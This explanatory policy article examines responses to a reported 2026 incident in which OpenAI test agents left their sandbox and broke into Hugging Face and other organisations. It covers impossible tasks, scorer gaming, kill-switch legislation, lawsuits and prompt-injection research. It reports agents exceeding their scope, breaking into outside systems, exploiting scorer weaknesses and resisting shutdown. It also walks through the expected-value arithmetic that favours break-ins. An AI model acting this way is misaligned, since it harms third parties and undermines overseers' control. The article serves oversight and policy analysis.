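Alignment training is the part of OpenAI's plan that could make agents more inclined to stay within scope. OpenAI intends to train models on the harm that unauthorised access does to third parties, discourage them from exploiting weaknesses in scorers, and set thresholds for intervening when a training run produces bad behaviour. It will also apply alignment tests to models that it uses only internally. These tests matter because the production prompts and tools that sharply reduced break-ins in testing give no protection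 when researchers leave them out.

The incident plan defines which behaviours staff must escalate and who can pause work, isolate systems or approve notifying outsiders. In June and July, different groups at OpenAI knew different parts of what the agents were doing, and the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the message board's significance.

### Impossible tasks and a way to stop

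OpenAI's plan contains no step to remove unsolvable tasks, although tasks that no model had ever solved dominated the agents' message board.

Developers have the strongest reason to remove impossible tasks from training, where rewarding a model for getting around one can teach it a lasting habit. Deciding what to remove from tests is harder, because a task that no current model can solve may still be possible, and developers want some of these tasks to show when a new model has improved. They could at least check each task that every model fails and run the doubtful ones under stricter isolation.

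Removing impossible tasks would not eliminate the behaviour, since agents in AISI's July incident also misbehaved on tasks they could have solved as intended. Customers will also give agents impossible tasks by accident, because files go missing and websites close. A model that was never tested on an impossible task might first be given one at a power company.

It may help more to give agents a permitted way to stop, which worked in every one of Anthropic's replays with its research model.

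The earlier inequality shows how much credit an agent might need for stopping. In the first example, an agent that can't pass honestly has an expected net gain of 3 points out of 100 from trying to break in. Suppose the scorer gives credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. An agent that is certain the task is impossible would then report it instead of trying to break in if the credit were more than 3 points.

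The credit works less well if the agent estimates that it still has some chance of passing honestly. Suppose it puts that chance at 10% and the chance that the task is impossible at 80%. Honest work then has an expected score of 10 points, and adding a break-in attempt raises it to 12.5. The credit would have to exceed about 15.6 points for reporting to score higher, because the agent expects to receive it only 80% of the time. Reporting would then also score higher than honest work alone, so the agent might abandon a task it could have solved.

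A small credit is therefore most useful for agents that have run out of ideas, as many on the July message board had. To award it, developers would also need to know which tasks are impossible. They could deliberately include some unsolvable tasks and check whether agents report them or look for a way around them.

Letting agents ask questions is harder because somebody has to answer them. If 20,000 agents each asked one question that took a person two minutes to answer, that would be about 667 hours of work. OpenAI offers a partial solution in Codex, where a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the Hugging Face attack, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A reviewer could also answer simple questions about scope and leave the difficult ones to people.

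### Who has to be told?

Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, argues that the public learned of the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. No existing policy on the risks of advanced models would have required them to tell the public or even a government body. Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, blames this gap on a focus on model releases. The US government had begun pressing companies to test models before selling them, but a company can use a model internally for months before it goes on sale.

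Toner suggests running today's pre-release tests on each company's best internal models, perhaps every quarter. In the longer run, she points to banking, where government examiners work inside large firms, and to industries with mandatory incident reports. More testing would give regulators a better idea of what unreleased models can do. But the July attack began in a test, so more testing would also create more chances of escape unless isolation improves.

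Incident reports would help potential victims more directly. An operator that hasn't noticed an intrusion, like two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered, can't replace its stolen passwords or check whether the intruder left anything behind. A reporting law would be more useful to infrastructure operators if it required developers to notify the affected organisation as well as the government.

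The main US responses had produced no new federal duty by late November.

| Response | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Require large developers to be able to shut models down and report serious incidents | In the Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Require developers to build in a way for people to shut systems down | Blocked in September |
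| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST write standards for identifying, monitoring and controlling agents | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Set federal rules for overseeing advanced AI and limit state rules, including on incident reports | Introduced; a sponsor has outlined changes, but the new text hasn't appeared |
| FedRAMP | Press cloud suppliers to fix known weaknesses faster | Existing policy, which its director defended in July |
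| California's lawsuit | Make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits | Filed on November 16; no ruling reported |

### A power to shut models down

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

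The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users or shut the system down completely. The companies would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, and fine a company as much as $20 million a day for defying the order.

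The bill would probably not have covered the July attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack. But a lawyer might argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The available text is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything, which may explain why it fits the case badly.

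The department could widen the definitions of covered companies and technology by rule, but the bill gives it no similar power over the exclusion for tests.

The bill fits better when a customer's agent strays into a utility's systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the shutdown power as a response to "catastrophic harm", but the bill also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", which requires no minimum level of damage. In such a scenario, a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this includes an agent that breaks in to finish its assigned task, because people gave it that goal and only its methods were unintended.

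Even a law that covered the July attack might not have stopped it. OpenAI began shutting down the test soon after it recognised the problem on July 19, and it disclosed the attack well within 15 days. But it recognised the problem too late to protect Hugging Face, and a shutdown power can't help until somebody knows which model to stop. Shutting everything down was also difficult. OpenAI reported that the research models' work had stopped by July 23, then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29.

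Lieu argues that the government needs a procedure in place before an emergency. In June, a Commerce Department export control order led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. He says the department was improvising with a trade tool that offered no graduated options. The bill allows smaller steps, such as slowing a model or restricting one capability. It also directs the department to consider whether a shutdown could itself disrupt critical infrastructure, which might happen if a utility depended on the model.

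Bill Gates has objected that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down" (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July agents did take over other people's computers, but OpenAI could still stop them because the models ran on its own machines. His preference fits that case fairly well. The Stop Rogue AI Act would add a standard way to tell who had built and was running the agents, which Hugging Face lacked.

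### Faster repairs and a lawsuit

FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for US federal agencies, responded within days. Its director, Pete Waterman, said on July 23 that "our world kind of unequivocally changed", according to MeriTalk. Some companies had complained that they couldn't fix known, internet-facing weaknesses as quickly as FedRAMP expected, and Waterman replied that such companies should not be selling software to anyone.

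Patching software faster makes it harder for agents to get in, and the July 19 intrusion at OpenAI used a publicly known Linux flaw. Faster patching would have helped less against the unreported flaws in the package repository or against valid passwords left in public. FedRAMP's requirements apply to cloud suppliers, so a local water company that uses an approved service may benefit, but its own exposed controller would still be exposed.

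California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a court to force changes at OpenAI. His complaint accuses the company of misleading the public and of developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. Boone reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance under state law because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. His argument rests on the risk of harm, since no public evidence shows that the July agents disrupted a utility or hospital.

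OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of every incident it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If that figure is right, outsiders have seen only a small part of the evidence on how often agents exceed their scope and what they look for. The figure alone isn't enough to tell how many of those agents reached a real outside system.

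Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), whereas OpenAI blames a rare combination of events. The warnings in May and June favour Bonta's view, although they pointed more clearly to an escape than to an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. It may be fair to object to being the only defendant, but if every major developer has identified the challenge, the attack is harder to describe as unforeseeable.

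Other states are also asking for information. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a coalition of 15. It says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. However, the main model was an internal prototype, so rules about releasing models would not have applied to it.

### Is existing practice enough?

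*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by Recorded Future, which sells information about security threats, argues that the agents mostly used familiar techniques. It notes that most of the agents' recovered actions belonged to failed attempts. The agents succeeded because they could keep trying quickly and without getting tired. Recorded Future accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove safeguards to measure what the models could do, but thinks OpenAI should have compensated with stricter isolation, separate credentials, limits on resources and automatic shutdown.

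OpenAI describes the attack as "a critical shift in the security landscape". It argues that defenders can no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when a security team assesses them one at a time. Waterman's remarks also support this view.

The two sides disagree less about defences than their language suggests. OpenAI says that groups of agents do not fundamentally change how intrusions work, and that basic practices such as limiting access and separating networks remain vital. Recorded Future agrees that the agents' independence brings a significant change in speed and scale. They mainly disagree about responsibility. OpenAI should have followed existing practice if that would have prevented the attack, but if the threat is new, it has a better excuse and everyone else has more work to do.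 OpenAI is also defending a lawsuit that depends partly on this question.

The case for a governance failure is strong against OpenAI, whose staff had warnings in May and June, and weaker against the victims. Good practice would have removed the exposed credentials, but an organization can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. It can only limit how far an intruder gets after exploiting the flaw.

Neither OpenAI nor Recorded Future says much about how agents choose their victims. OpenAI mainly warns other organisations that human attackers will deliberately use groups of agents, while Recorded Future warns companies about the agents they deploy themselves. Existing controls can work against an agent looking for information, but only at organisations that saw a need for them and put them in place.

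The AI Now Institute, a research group, advises organisations not to use agents at all in critical infrastructure, cyber defence or national security. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check untrusted software for security problems, and showed that instructions hidden in the software could make an agent run an attacker's commands on its user's computer. This attack, called *prompt injection*, works because a model can't reliably separate the data it is reading from the instructions it should follow. AI Now believes developers can't fix this within current models.

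AI Now's evidence is about agents that an attacker has hijacked, not agents that leave their scope unprompted. Its advice would still help with both, because an operator with no agents can't have one move from an office task into its control systems. But even a complete ban on AI would not protect a utility from someone else's agent, such as one being tested at an unrelated company.

The government agencies are more permissive. They allow agents for low-risk work, and they allow AI in OT if a person is involved in important decisions. AI Now doubts that human approval protects much, because people who must approve many requests under time pressure get tired and start trusting the machine. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on frequent approvals, but a weaker one if an operator reserves approval for a few rare actions and uses separate barriers to block the rest.

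A ban would also limit defenders. Recorded Future expects that they will need agents to keep up with attacks by other agents. AI Now's advice extends to agents that read untrusted data and inform security decisions. Following it could rule out some tools for sorting alerts, possibly including the kind that helped Hugging Face in July.
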